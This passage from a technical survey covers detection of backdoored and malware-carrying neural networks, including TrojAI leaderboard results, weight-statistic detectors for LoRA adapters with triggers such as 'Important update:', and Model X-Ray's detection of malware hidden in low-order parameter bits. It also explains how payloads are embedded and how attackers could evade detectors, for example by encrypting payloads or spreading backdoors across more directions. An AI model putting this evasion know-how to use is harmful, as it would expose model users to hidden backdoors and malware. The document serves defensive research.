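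Subtracting the reference model helps a linear detector only when combined with the division in the second step. Subtraction alone shifts every model by the same amount, and the detector can adjust its threshold to match. Suppose a parameter is 0.500 in the reference model. Fine-tuning moves it to 0.502 in model A, where changes in the parameter's table have a standard deviation of 0.001, and to 0.504 in model B, which was trained for longer and where the standard deviation is 0.004. Subtracting and then dividing gives 2 for model A and 1 for model B, so A's change is more unusual. Without the subtraction, the second step would divide by the standard deviation of the table's raw values, perhaps 0.05 in both models. The results would be 10.04 and 10.08, and B would look more unusual just because it was trained for longer.

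Huster and colleagues tuned only one setting for each detector, the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. They tried values from 0.0001 to 10,000, and for each value they held out a random tenth of the training models 30 times. With only one setting to adjust, they had few opportunities to fit the detector to chance patterns in the training set.

### Results on TrojAI

TrojAI's leaderboard was a fair test of this method because the organisers kept the test models on their own server, so the detector's developers could not use them to choose its 1,000 parameters. In Simon's gene simulation, using test data to make this kind of choice made worthless classifiers look good.

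| Round | Type of model | Training models per architecture | AUC | Best rival's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 40 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 119 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 40 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 111 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The rivals generally tailored their methods to each round, while Huster and colleagues used the same method throughout. They also tested it with individual steps left out. Without the reference model, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. It did not change in rounds 14 and 16, where the models started from random parameters and had no common reference. Without selecting 25 tables, the AUC fell by 0.06 in round 15 and 0.07 in round 16.

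Round 13 was the one clear failure. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main reason, since the detector had just as few per architecture in round 15 and did very well. The mismatch between the round's training and test models is a more likely reason. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, the US standards agency's page on the round, lists 192 test models. If half had backdoors, as NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* reports for the training models, random guessing would give an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. All seven versions of the detector scored between 0.51 and 0.56, so there is no sign that any of them detected the backdoors.

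The competing method that reached an AUC of 0.93 used trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes a model misbehave. No other method on the leaderboard scored above 0.8 in that round. This search runs the suspect model many times and takes far more computation than reading 1,000 parameters, but it depends less on whether the training models resemble the suspect model.

More examples helped in round 9, where each detector had only about 23 training models. After the organisers released the test models, Huster and colleagues added them to the training set, giving each detector roughly 93, and tested on a third set of models. All nine detectors then had AUCs of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. The extra examples improved the worst detectors but did not make the method reliable, so the earlier poor results probably came both from having too few examples and from backdoors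 that were hard to find in the parameters.

### Sorting the parameters

For networks trained from scratch, Huster and colleagues removed the effect of neuron order by sorting the numbers in each table from smallest to largest before selecting any. The small network described earlier had tables (2, 5) and (3, 7), which became (5, 2) and (7, 3) when its neurons were swapped. Sorting gives (2, 5) and (3, 7) for both versions.

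Sorting also discards information, so the detector can't tell some different networks apart. A network with tables (2, 5) and (7, 3) has the same numbers as the original after sorting, but for an input of 1 it gives 7 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 29, while the original gives 3 × 2 + 7 × 5 = 41.

| Models | Started from | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge, handwritten digits | Random parameters | 0.54 | 0.87 |
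| Trojan Detection Challenge, CIFAR-10 | Random parameters | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, CIFAR-100 | Random parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, traffic signs | Random parameters | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | Pretrained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

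Sorting produces large gains for networks trained from scratch, and two of its losses for fine-tuned networks are also large. The size of the losses is uncertain, though, because the sorted and unsorted detectors both scored 0.99 on the leaderboard for round 11, which used fine-tuned models. In round 15, which also used fine-tuned models, sorting lowered the leaderboard score from 0.97 to 0.81.

Some networks trained from scratch also don't need sorting. The game-playing agents in rounds 14 and 16 started from random parameters, yet the unsorted detector scored 1.00 and 0.89 on them, no worse than the sorted one. A defender who doesn't know how a group of models was initialized could test both versions on held-out examples.

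### How many models were enough

Huster and colleagues gradually increased the number of training models on the Trojan Detection Challenge. A few were enough for some architectures, but the method generally needed about 50 to work well.

The detector needed fewer training models in a more controlled experiment, which used 400 classifiers trained from scratch on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Some were convolutional networks and the rest were fully connected networks, where every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. Some of the classifiers had a backdoor with a checkerboard trigger, others had one with a watermark trigger, and the rest were clean. The backdoors worked every time and did not lower accuracy on clean images. With sorting, 20 training models gave an AUC above 0.95 for both designs. Without sorting, the detector did very badly, especially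 on the convolutional networks.

Twenty models is surprisingly few, given how many parameters can separate 20 models by chance. Besides aligning the models, sorting probably reduces this risk. The middle value in a sorted table of a million numbers is the median, which varies little from one clean network to the next, so a small but consistent shift stands out. Neighbouring values are also nearly equal, so a million sorted values offer far fewer than a million independent chances of a misleading match.

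Huster and colleagues used the same classifiers to test the detector on a trigger it had not seen. They trained it on clean models and models with one trigger, then tested it on other clean models and models with the other trigger.

| Network design | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
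| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The sorted detector must have learned something that both kinds of backdoor have in common. But the test changed only the trigger. The same people made all the models, using the same pictures and network designs, so the test was much easier for a detector than round 13.

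Other methods improve more slowly with extra examples. Reese and colleagues' TopoTrigger uses trigger inversion to reconstruct several possible triggers for an image classifier. A second network then predicts from the triggers' shapes, colours and effects whether the classifier has a backdoor. TopoTrigger's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models, so going from 1,000 models to 10,000 would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

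### Statistics for each layer

A detector can summarise each table instead of selecting parameters from it. One TrojAI team, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in California, combined the minimum, maximum, mean, median and singular values mentioned earlier with other measures. These included the spread and symmetry of the values, norms (the overall size of the numbers in a table) and rank (the number of independent rows).

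The team computed these statistics for whole layers or for individual channels, which are the parallel streams of data in an image network, such as the red part of a picture. Whole-layer statistics give a shorter description, but channel statistics can reveal a change that a layer's average would hide. The classifiers were random forests and similar methods, which combine the votes of many small decision trees.

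| Round | Type of model | AUC | Cross-entropy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
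| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Each running time covers all the models in a round. Round 13 took so long because the team extracted many features and computed singular values for many tables.

In rounds 14 and 15, these statistics did almost as well as the 1,000 parameters of Huster and colleagues. They did better in round 16 (0.95 against 0.89) and much better in round 13 (0.75 against 0.52). A coarse summary may depend less on the details of how the training models were made, although one mismatched round is weak evidence for this.

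The cross-entropy scores show a weakness that the AUC does not. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that gave every model a 50% chance of being malicious would score 0.69. In round 18 the ICSI detector scored 0.97. Its ranking of the models was still informative, but a user who took its probabilities at face value would have been worse off than with no detector. Reese and colleagues attribute such scores to occasional mistakes made with high confidence. They also point out that detectors based on parameters cannot produce the trigger, so a user who gets a warning has no proof that the model is malicious.

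### Networks that ignore neuron order

A third option is to let the detector learn its own summary, but to build it so that neuron order cannot affect the result. The earlier formula with four coefficients does this for a list of numbers, because it depends only on their sum and the sum of their squares. These are 7 and 29 for both (2, 5) and (5, 2). A neural network can do the same with more flexible functions by applying one function to every number, adding the results and processing the total.

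A table is harder because its rows and columns can both change order, and the relationship between them matters. For example:

| Table | Numbers after sorting | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| First row (1, 0), second row (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| First row (1, 1), second row (0, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.41 and 0 |

Sorting makes the two tables look identical, even though no reordering of rows and columns turns one into the other. Their singular values differ, because the first table has two equal nonzero singular values and the second has only one. Singular values suit this problem well because reordering rows or columns doesn't change them.

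SRI International, a research institute on another TrojAI team, built networks that can learn more summaries of this type. Each layer multiplies entries that share a row or a column and adds up the products, so the result does not depend on the order. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou et al., 2023) applied the same principle to networks that read all of another network's parameters, and found it effective for tasks such as predicting how well a classifier would do on new data.

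Results for backdoors have been mixed. SRI's simpler version uses histograms that count how many parameters and singular values fall into each of 100 ranges. It had an AUC of 0.98 on a round of game-playing agents but 0.68 on round 11, where using the 1,000 selected parameters gave 0.99. On the first malware-detection round, it scored 0.67. A version that used the raw parameters scored 0.80, while the ICSI team got 0.99 with hand-picked statistics.

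The raw version also needs a lot of memory. Ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, which is tiny for a language model, did not fit on a 24 GB graphics card. Reese and colleagues suggest two reasons for the modest scores. Histograms may leave out too much, and SRI made its networks ignore the order of the layers as well as the neurons, hoping they would work on unfamiliar architectures. The order of the layers is meaningful, so ignoring it may have discarded useful evidence.

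SRI did better when it gave the detector more than the network's parameters. In round 11, gradients raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90. These measure how small changes to each parameter would affect the network's output on inputs that might contain a trigger. In round 13, gradients were little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51, but a record of which objects the network mistook for which others raised the AUC to 0.76.

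### Twenty numbers for an adapter

Adapters allow an even shorter description. Sun and colleagues' PEFTGuard takes more than a billion numbers as input for each Llama-2-7B adapter, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use 20. They look at one layer's attention mechanism, which determines how much each word draws on the others. For each of its four tables (query, key, value and output), they compute five statistics of ΔW, the adapter's full-sized table of changes.

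If r is the adapter's rank, ΔW has at most r singular values above zero, written σ₁ to σᵣ from largest to smallest. The five statistics are:

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), which measures the total size of the changes;
- the concentration, E = σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ), which is the largest singular value's share of the total;
- the entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ), where pⱼ is σⱼ's share of the total, which is high when the shares are even;
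- the kurtosis of the numbers in ΔW, which is high when a few of them are far larger than the rest.

Here are the first four for two made-up adapters of rank 4:

| Singular values | Largest | Frobenius norm | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 5, 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.17 |

Both adapters change the model by the same total amount, but the second concentrates its changes in one direction. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to look more like the second. A backdoor that gives one fixed response to one fixed trigger is a simple rule, and a change in a single direction can encode much of it.

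Kurtosis is the average of the fourth power of each number's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Ten numbers have a kurtosis of 1 if five are 1 and five are −1, and a kurtosis of 5 if eight are 0 and the other two are 2 and −2.

The singular values take little computation. ΔW may have thousands of rows and columns, but a standard shortcut reduces it to an r by r matrix with the same non-zero singular values. This matrix is 16 by 16 for the rank-16 adapters in the main experiment. Computing the kurtosis still requires the full ΔW.

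For each of three language models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, the researchers made 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. The clean ones covered eight datasets, including instructions, mathematics, coding and film reviews. Half the backdoored ones were triggered by the rare string "cf" and half by the phrase "Important update:", and 1% to 5% of their training examples were poisoned. The researchers trained a logistic regression on a random 80% of the adapters and used the rest to set the threshold. The detectors made no mistakes on a test set of another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each language model.

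No single statistic would have been enough. This table gives the average AUC of each one alone, over the four attention tables and the 500 adapters used to build the detector:

| Language model | Largest singular value | Frobenius norm | Concentration | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
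| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The size of the changes was the weakest clue, and the best clue differed between language models. Among the attention matrices, the detectors relied mostly on the value matrix for Qwen and on the query and value matrices for Gemma. A defender therefore needs a new set of labelled adapters for each model family.

The attacks may have been unusually easy to detect. The backdoors' output included variants of "hack", and in a separate test on Llama the researchers could sometimes identify these words directly from the parameters. They listed the 20 words or word pieces most favoured by the strongest direction in the output table's changes. A variant of "hack" ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but was usually missing from the list when 1% were. A backdoor whose response varies with the question might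 not produce such a concentrated change.

The experiments applied LoRA at layer 21 because clean and backdoored adapters were much harder to separate in early layers. If the test adapters changed only that layer, the attacker could put the backdoor in only four weight matrices, while the Llama-2-7B adapters in PADBench usually change 64.

### What 50 correct answers can prove

A detector with no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a substantial false positive rate. The earlier limit of 3/n is an approximation, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives the exact version. For n clean models without a false alarm, the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is

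p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 50, this gives 5.8%. At that false positive rate, a detector would raise about 2,800 false alarms on the 48,007 LoRA models counted on Hugging Face in 2025. The same limit applies to the rate of missed backdoors, since each test also had 50 backdoored adapters.

| Clean models tested without a false alarm | Highest plausible false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
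| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The three language models together have 150 clean adapters, which puts an upper limit of 2.0% on the three detectors' average false-positive rate. Showing that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one clean adapter in 1,000 would require testing it on about 3,000 of them without an error. A defender could make that many, because clean adapters take no more resources to make than backdoored ones.

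All these limits are valid only if the test adapters are a random sample of those the detector will be used on. The test set used the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the training set, and its clean adapters came from four of the same eight datasets. The 5.8% limit therefore does not apply to adapters with a different trigger, or to harmless adapters for unusual tasks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. They acknowledge that an informed attacker could spread the backdoor over more directions, though this might make it less effective.

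### A single statistic on two models

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained 30 backdoored and 4 clean adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B and computed 19 statistics for each. One statistic alone separated the two groups perfectly. This statistic measures how much the size of an adapter's changes to the model's weights varies across its 196 tables, after correcting for each table's dimensions. The clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001), and the backdoored ones between 1.062 and 1.119.

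The separation is unlikely to be due to chance. A statistic unrelated to the backdoor would separate 4 clean adapters from 30 others about once in 23,000 tries, so the probability of this happening at least once in 19 attempts is below one in 1,000.

Yet the statistic nearly failed on a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-7B, where its AUC was 0.645 on 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters. The best of the other statistics reached an AUC of 0.697 and caught only 9 of the 19 at a threshold with no false alarms. The main cause was the random numbers used to start each adapter's training. The backdoor's average effect on the statistic was about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, but only about a quarter of it on the larger one. A defender cannot correct for this by comparing adapters with the same random start, because only the attacker knows which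 start the suspect adapter had.

These results also conflict with those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on what to look for. In Lelle's adapters, the size of the changes was the best clue, and their concentration in a few directions was nearly useless, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. The results may disagree because the attacks were quite different. Lelle's backdoor made a classifier label dangerous prompts as harmless and had no special word to output. His adapters also changed every layer, and the largest differences were outside the attention tables, in a part of each layer that the 20-number detector doesn't use.

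A further test on Llama-3.2-1B shows how easily a small collection can give misleading results. The test used only three clean and three backdoored adapters. Four of the statistics separated the two groups perfectly, though the one that had worked on the smaller Qwen model scored only 0.56. With groups this small, a meaningless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly, so about two out of 19 such statistics would do so by chance.

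Even on the same language model, the threshold has to change with the adapter's rank. The statistic separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly at ranks 8 and 32, but the threshold set at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An adapter's configuration file gives its rank, so a defender can look up the right threshold if someone has already set it using labelled adapters of that rank.

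## How could six models be enough to detect hidden malware?

Detecting a hidden payload can take far fewer examples than detecting a backdoor, because the payload makes the same kind of change to thousands or millions of parameters. One attacked model therefore gives a detector many observations of the attack. In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin trained a detector on three clean models and three attacked ones, and it detected payloads in network designs that were not in its training set. But they tested it on only a few clean models and on unusually conspicuous payloads, so six examples may not be enough against a real attacker.

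### Malware in the low-order bits

In a 32-bit parameter, one bit gives the sign, eight give a power of 2, and the remaining 23, called the mantissa, give a fraction. For instance, 0.15625 is 2^(−3) × 1.25, and the mantissa encodes the 0.25. Changing its last eight bits can raise the number to 0.156254 at most, so these bits are a good place to hide a payload.

The embedding rate is the share of a model's bits that the payload occupies. If every parameter has s bits and the attacker overwrites the last X bits of each, the rate is X/s. Overwriting 8 of 32 bits gives a rate of 25%, enough to hide 25 MB in a 100 MB model.

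Overwriting more bits makes more room but eventually ruins the network. Gilkarov and Dubin measured the effect on the accuracy of standard image classifiers:

| Network | Clean | 8 bits | 16 bits | 20 bits | 22 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3Small | 68% | 68% | 67% | 5% | 0% |
| DenseNet121 | 74% | 74% | 74% | 71% | 9% |
| ResNet50 | 74% | 74% | 74% | 70% | 11% |

A user would notice nothing if an attacker overwrote up to 16 bits of each 32-bit parameter, a rate of 50%. The limit depends on the network. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites experiments on ten types of model in which researchers could overwrite between 19 and 27 bits per parameter without harming performance.

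Wang and colleagues hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB AlexNet, a rate of 21%. They overwrote three of the four bytes of each parameter in the neurons they chose, not just the low-order bits, so one neuron with 6,400 inputs can hold 19,200 bytes. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) gives a rate of slightly more than 48% for Wang and colleagues' follow-up work, which used low-order bits.

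### The detector that needed 40,000 models

Gilkarov and Dubin (2023), in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, had already built a detector for payloads hidden in low-order bits. They took large public collections of tiny image classifiers, with about 2,000 parameters each, and made an attacked copy of every network. They trained on 80% of each collection, which for a collection of 50,000 networks is 40,000, or 80,000 counting the attacked copies.

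A separate detector was trained for each collection of models and each number of overwritten bits. The best version took the raw parameters as input and worked well when the payload took up at least 18 bits of each parameter, or 56%. An attacker could evade it by overwriting fewer bits.

A weaker version used only one number per network, the error of a program trained to compress and reconstruct clean networks. When the payload took up one bit per parameter, one type of classifier using this number was right only 25% to 32% of the time, much worse than guessing. This is probably because a clean network and its one-bit copy are almost identical. If one was in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier would tend to give the test network the same label as the training network, which is always wrong. Model X-Ray's main tests avoid this problem by keeping all versions of an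 architecture together in either the training set or the test set.

### Turning a network into a picture

Model X-Ray uses few-shot learning, a group of methods meant to classify from only a handful of examples per class. Many of these methods work on images, so Gilkarov and Dubin first turn each network into a greyscale picture.

The program splits every 32-bit parameter into four bytes and treats each byte as a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The first bytes of all the parameters form one square, the second bytes form another, and so on. The four squares together make up the picture. A network with 4 million parameters gives four squares of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. The program then shrinks the picture to 100 by 100 or 256 by 256 pixels.

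An eight-bit payload replaces the whole fourth byte of each parameter, so it alters only one quarter of the picture. A two-bit payload alters the same quarter but changes each pixel's brightness by at most 3, which is much harder to see.

A convolutional network f then converts each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, which works like a set of coordinates. The network is trained to place clean models close together and attacked models close together, with a gap between the two groups. Each training step uses a triplet consisting of an anchor a, a positive p from the same class and a negative n from the other class. With three models in each class, there are three choices of anchor, two of positive and three of negative, so each class provides 18 triplets and the six models give 36.

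The loss, which training tries to reduce, comes from FaceNet, a face-recognition system from 2015. In general form it is

L = max(0, d(f(a), f(p)) − d(f(a), f(n)) + m),

where d measures the distance between two embeddings (FaceNet uses the squared distance) and m is a margin that the designer chooses. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the positive is 0.3 from the anchor and the negative is 0.6 away. The loss is 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2, so training moves the negative further away or the positive closer. Once the negative is at least 0.8 away, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

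To classify a new model, the detector averages the embeddings of the clean training models to get one centre and those of the attacked models to get another. It then gives the new model the label of the nearer centre. In one illustration, a model is 0.27 from the clean centre and 0.56 from the attacked one, so the detector labels it clean. Gilkarov and Dubin also tried a second rule, which copies the label of the nearest training model.

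### Results with six training models

To compare Model X-Ray with the earlier detector, Gilkarov and Dubin trained it on three of the tiny networks and an attacked copy of each. They repeated this 30 times for each number of overwritten bits. With 18 to 23 bits, the new detector did about as well as the old one. With 8 to 18 bits, where the old one failed, the new one was roughly 85% to 100% accurate. The claimed reduction from 40,000 models to six therefore comes from networks with about 2,000 parameters and the same architecture, and the attacked copies all carried the same malware file.

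Their main experiment used standard image classifiers with up to 10 million parameters. The training set contained MobileNet, MobileNetV3Large, NASNetMobile and an attacked copy of each. The test set contained clean and attacked versions of five other architectures. The table gives the best average accuracy they reported, over 50 repetitions, when the training and test payloads took up the same number of bits:

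| Bits overwritten | Embedding rate | Accuracy on five new architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | about 55–65% |
| 3 | 9% | 60% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% |
| 6 or more | 19% or more | 100% |

The paper's abstract claims success at rates as low as 6% "in some cases". This presumably refers to the two-bit result, which is only a little better than guessing.

They also tested these detectors on 14 larger architectures, with 10 to 100 million parameters and different malware. The better of two embedding networks was at least 70% accurate at 6 bits or more and made no mistakes at 16 bits or more.

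A defender doesn't know how many bits an attacker has used, so a practical detector has to work for any number. Gilkarov and Dubin measured this with a weighted average. Accuracy on clean models counts for half the score and accuracy on attacked models for the other half, with more weight on the subtlest payloads. Detectors trained on four-bit payloads scored highest, at about 85%. A detector could get that score by catching every attacked model but wrongly flagging 30% of clean ones.

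The test sets were also very small. By the formula used earlier for adapters, a detector that makes no mistakes on five clean models could still have a false positive rate as high as 45%, or 19% with 14 clean models. Repeating the training 50 times shows how much the results depend on its random starting point but adds no new test models. Two of the five small architectures, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3Small, were closely related to networks in the training set.

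### Why a few examples can be enough

A simple calculation shows how much evidence one attacked network can contain. The fourth bytes of a clean network's parameters are close to random. Gilkarov and Dubin found that each additional overwritten bit roughly halved the number of parameters that kept their old value by chance, as it would if the bits were random. Random bytes average 127.5, with a standard deviation of about 74.

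The bytes of a program are not random. Many are zeros, for instance, so suppose the payload's bytes average 100. The average of n random bytes typically differs from 127.5 by about 74/√n. For a network with 2,000 parameters, this is 1.65, so the payload's shift of 27.5 is about 17 times the normal variation. For 4 million parameters, it is about 740 times.

The detector still has to learn which property to measure, but a few examples may be enough for that. Like MalConv, it can learn a pattern in one place and recognise it elsewhere. Three attacked networks with 4 million parameters each give it 12 million overwritten parameters to learn from. These contain copies of the same malware, so they are not independent examples, but they hold far more information than you would expect from three labels.

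A backdoor has no such repetition. It may change just as many parameters, but the change to each one depends on the trigger, the task and the parameter's place in the network. A filter that has learned a backdoor's pattern in one part of the network can't be expected to find the same pattern in another. A backdoored network is therefore much closer to a single example than to many, which helps explain why the backdoor detectors described earlier usually needed dozens or hundreds of networks.

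Repetition within a model also can't show how clean models differ from one another. Suppose a developer trains a network with 16-bit parameters and saves it in a 32-bit format. A common 16-bit format has a 10-bit mantissa, so the conversion fills the last 13 bits of the new mantissa with zeros, which makes the fourth quarter of the picture completely black. This clean network looks very different from one with random low-order bits, and a detector that had seen only three clean examples might well flag it.

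### What the detector may have learned

Gilkarov and Dubin repeated each malware file until it filled the chosen bits of every parameter. The median Windows program in Bommarito's collection is 153 KB, so it would appear about 26 times in the fourth bytes of a 4-million-parameter network. The repetition could produce a regular texture in the picture. A real attacker needs only one copy, which would change fewer than 4% of the parameters. In their earlier paper, they acknowledged that filling the whole network leaves a "global footprint across the weights" and that a real payload might change only some of them.

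The detector may also have learned to recognise a particular file. A network with 2,000 parameters has room for only the first 2,000 bytes of the malware at eight bits per parameter, so every attacked network in the direct comparison had the same fourth bytes in the same order. The detector could have classified the test networks correctly by memorising those bytes. Memorisation cannot explain the results on the 14 larger architectures, which carried different malware, so those results are better evidence that the detector learned something general about program files in low-order bits.

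An attacker could also encrypt the payload. Replacing random bits with the random-looking bits of an encrypted file would leave the average brightness unchanged and might leave no visible pattern. The higher bits of the mantissa are less evenly distributed in clean networks, so an encrypted payload that reached them might still be detectable. Gilkarov and Dubin describe using random payloads for networks with more than 300 million parameters, but their reported experiments used networks with at most 100 million.

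Researchers could learn more about what the detector responds to by hiding a single copy of the malware, an encrypted copy and a harmless file of the same size in the same networks. If the detector caught the repeated malware but missed the single copy, it would be much less useful than its accuracy suggests. Flagging the harmless file would matter less, because a user would still want to know that a model contained hidden data.

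### The test on a different hiding method

Gilkarov and Dubin also claim that some of their detectors recognised MaleficNet, an attack published in 2022 that the detectors had not been trained on. MaleficNet spreads each bit of the payload over many parameters by slightly changing their values, instead of overwriting low-order bits. It also adds error-correcting codes so that the payload can survive some damage.

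The test set had 3 clean networks and 13 attacked versions of them, and the best reported accuracy was 80%. Labelling every network malicious would have been right for 13 of the 16, or 81%, so by that comparison the detector learned nothing useful about MaleficNet.

But all six accuracies in the paper's table match the average of the accuracy on clean networks and the accuracy on attacked ones, rounded down. The 80% is probably not the share of all 16 networks classified correctly, since 12 correct answers would give 75% and 13 would give 81%. If it is an average, the detector was right about all 3 clean networks and 8 of the 13 attacked ones. Always answering "malicious" would then score only 50%, so comparing the detector's 80% with 81% is unfair to the detector. Still, it would have missed five attacked networks and been right about 11 of the 16 overall, or 69%.

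A more serious problem is that Gilkarov and Dubin used the MaleficNet test set both to select the detectors and to measure their accuracy. Their main experiment produced about 2,300 trained detectors, from 23 payload sizes, 50 repetitions and two embedding networks. They kept those that were at least 60% accurate on the MaleficNet models, then listed the three for each classification rule that scored highest on ordinary payloads.

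Chance alone could produce many results this good. If 2,300 detectors labelled the 16 networks by coin toss, about 80 would correctly label all the clean networks and at least eight of the attacked ones. The selected detectors were not guessing at random, since they also did fairly well on ordinary payloads. But a defender who trained one detector would have no reason to expect 80% accuracy on MaleficNet. The embedding network that did better on ordinary payloads had no success on MaleficNet.

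Gilkarov and Dubin call the best result "motivating" and recommend that future work study such attacks directly. A fair test would require choosing one detector first and then trying it on new MaleficNet models and many more clean ones.

### Language models and later defences

Model X-Ray's experiments covered only image classifiers with 32-bit parameters. The four-part picture does not suit the smaller number formats common in language models. Gilkarov and Dubin suggest making a picture from just the last byte of each 16-bit parameter, but they did not test this.

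Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *MEASER* that a newer method of hiding malware in language models escaped Gilkarov and Dubin's earlier detector. They also think extracting such a detector's features from billions of parameters would take too much computation. They did not report testing Model X-Ray.

Some recent detectors for language models address a different problem, in which an attacker trains a model to conceal secrets in the text it writes. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to recover these secrets from a model's final layers. The probes were substantially more accurate on malicious models than on the original ones. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) found a similar difference in five language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each trained to conceal 32-bit secrets. These probes are unlikely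 to help with malware in low-order bits, because it barely affects the network's activity.

Defenders can also try to prevent the attack without detecting it. In 2025, Gilkarov and Dubin proposed scrambling a model's parameters when its owner saves it, then restoring and checking them when someone loads it. This protects against later tampering, but not against malware the owner put there.

A user can instead reorder the neurons of a downloaded model, which leaves its function intact but moves the malware's bytes out of the positions the extraction program reads. An earlier version of this defence, also by Gilkarov and Dubin, moved only 60% of a language model's parameters, according to Wood and Stringer (2026) in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*. Wood and Stringer's version moves all of them. In tests on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, it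 destroyed the payload every time, while the earlier version never did so when the payload was in the table that represents the model's vocabulary. Rounding errors from the reordering changed TinyLlama's most likely next token in only about 1% of cases.

Wood and Stringer also show that an attacker can hide a payload without changing the parameters' values, which would leave nothing unusual in the low-order bits. They conclude that defenders cannot rely on detection and should reorder the parameters of any model from an untrusted source. But reordering would not remove a backdoor, because a backdoor is part of the function the network computes.

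## Can a detector work without any malicious examples?

A defender can build a detector without training it on malicious models. One way is to train it on clean models and flag whatever differs from them. This works well for detecting harmful code that runs when a model is loaded, but much less reliably for backdoors. The other way is to check for a property that backdoors should share, such as a small input pattern that changes the model's behaviour. Both still need some malicious models to set thresholds and measure how many attacks the detector misses, though usually fewer than training requires.

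### Drawing a boundary around clean models

A one-class support vector machine treats each model's features as the coordinates of a point and draws a boundary around the region where most clean models lie. It measures the similarity of two points, usually as e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between them and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. A new model's score is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training models. Training sets the weights and a threshold, and the detector flags any model that scores below the threshold.

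Suppose the only feature is the number of files a model opens, and three clean models open 10, 12 and 14. With γ at 0.1 and equal weights of one third, a new model that opens 12 files scores 0.78 and one that opens 10 scores 0.62. A model that opens 20 scores 0.01, so a threshold of 0.6 would flag it. The defender also chooses a setting called ν, which caps the share of training models allowed outside the boundary. A higher ν gives a tighter boundary, which catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

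This method's weakness is that unusual models are not necessarily malicious. A harmless model for a rare task may fall outside the boundary, and a malicious one that resembles ordinary models will fall inside it. The method therefore works only if it uses features that attacks must change but that vary little among harmless models. Model outputs did not reliably meet that condition for backdoors, since the clean-only version of Meta Neural Trojan Detection was no better than guessing on two of its nine tests.

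### Watching a model load

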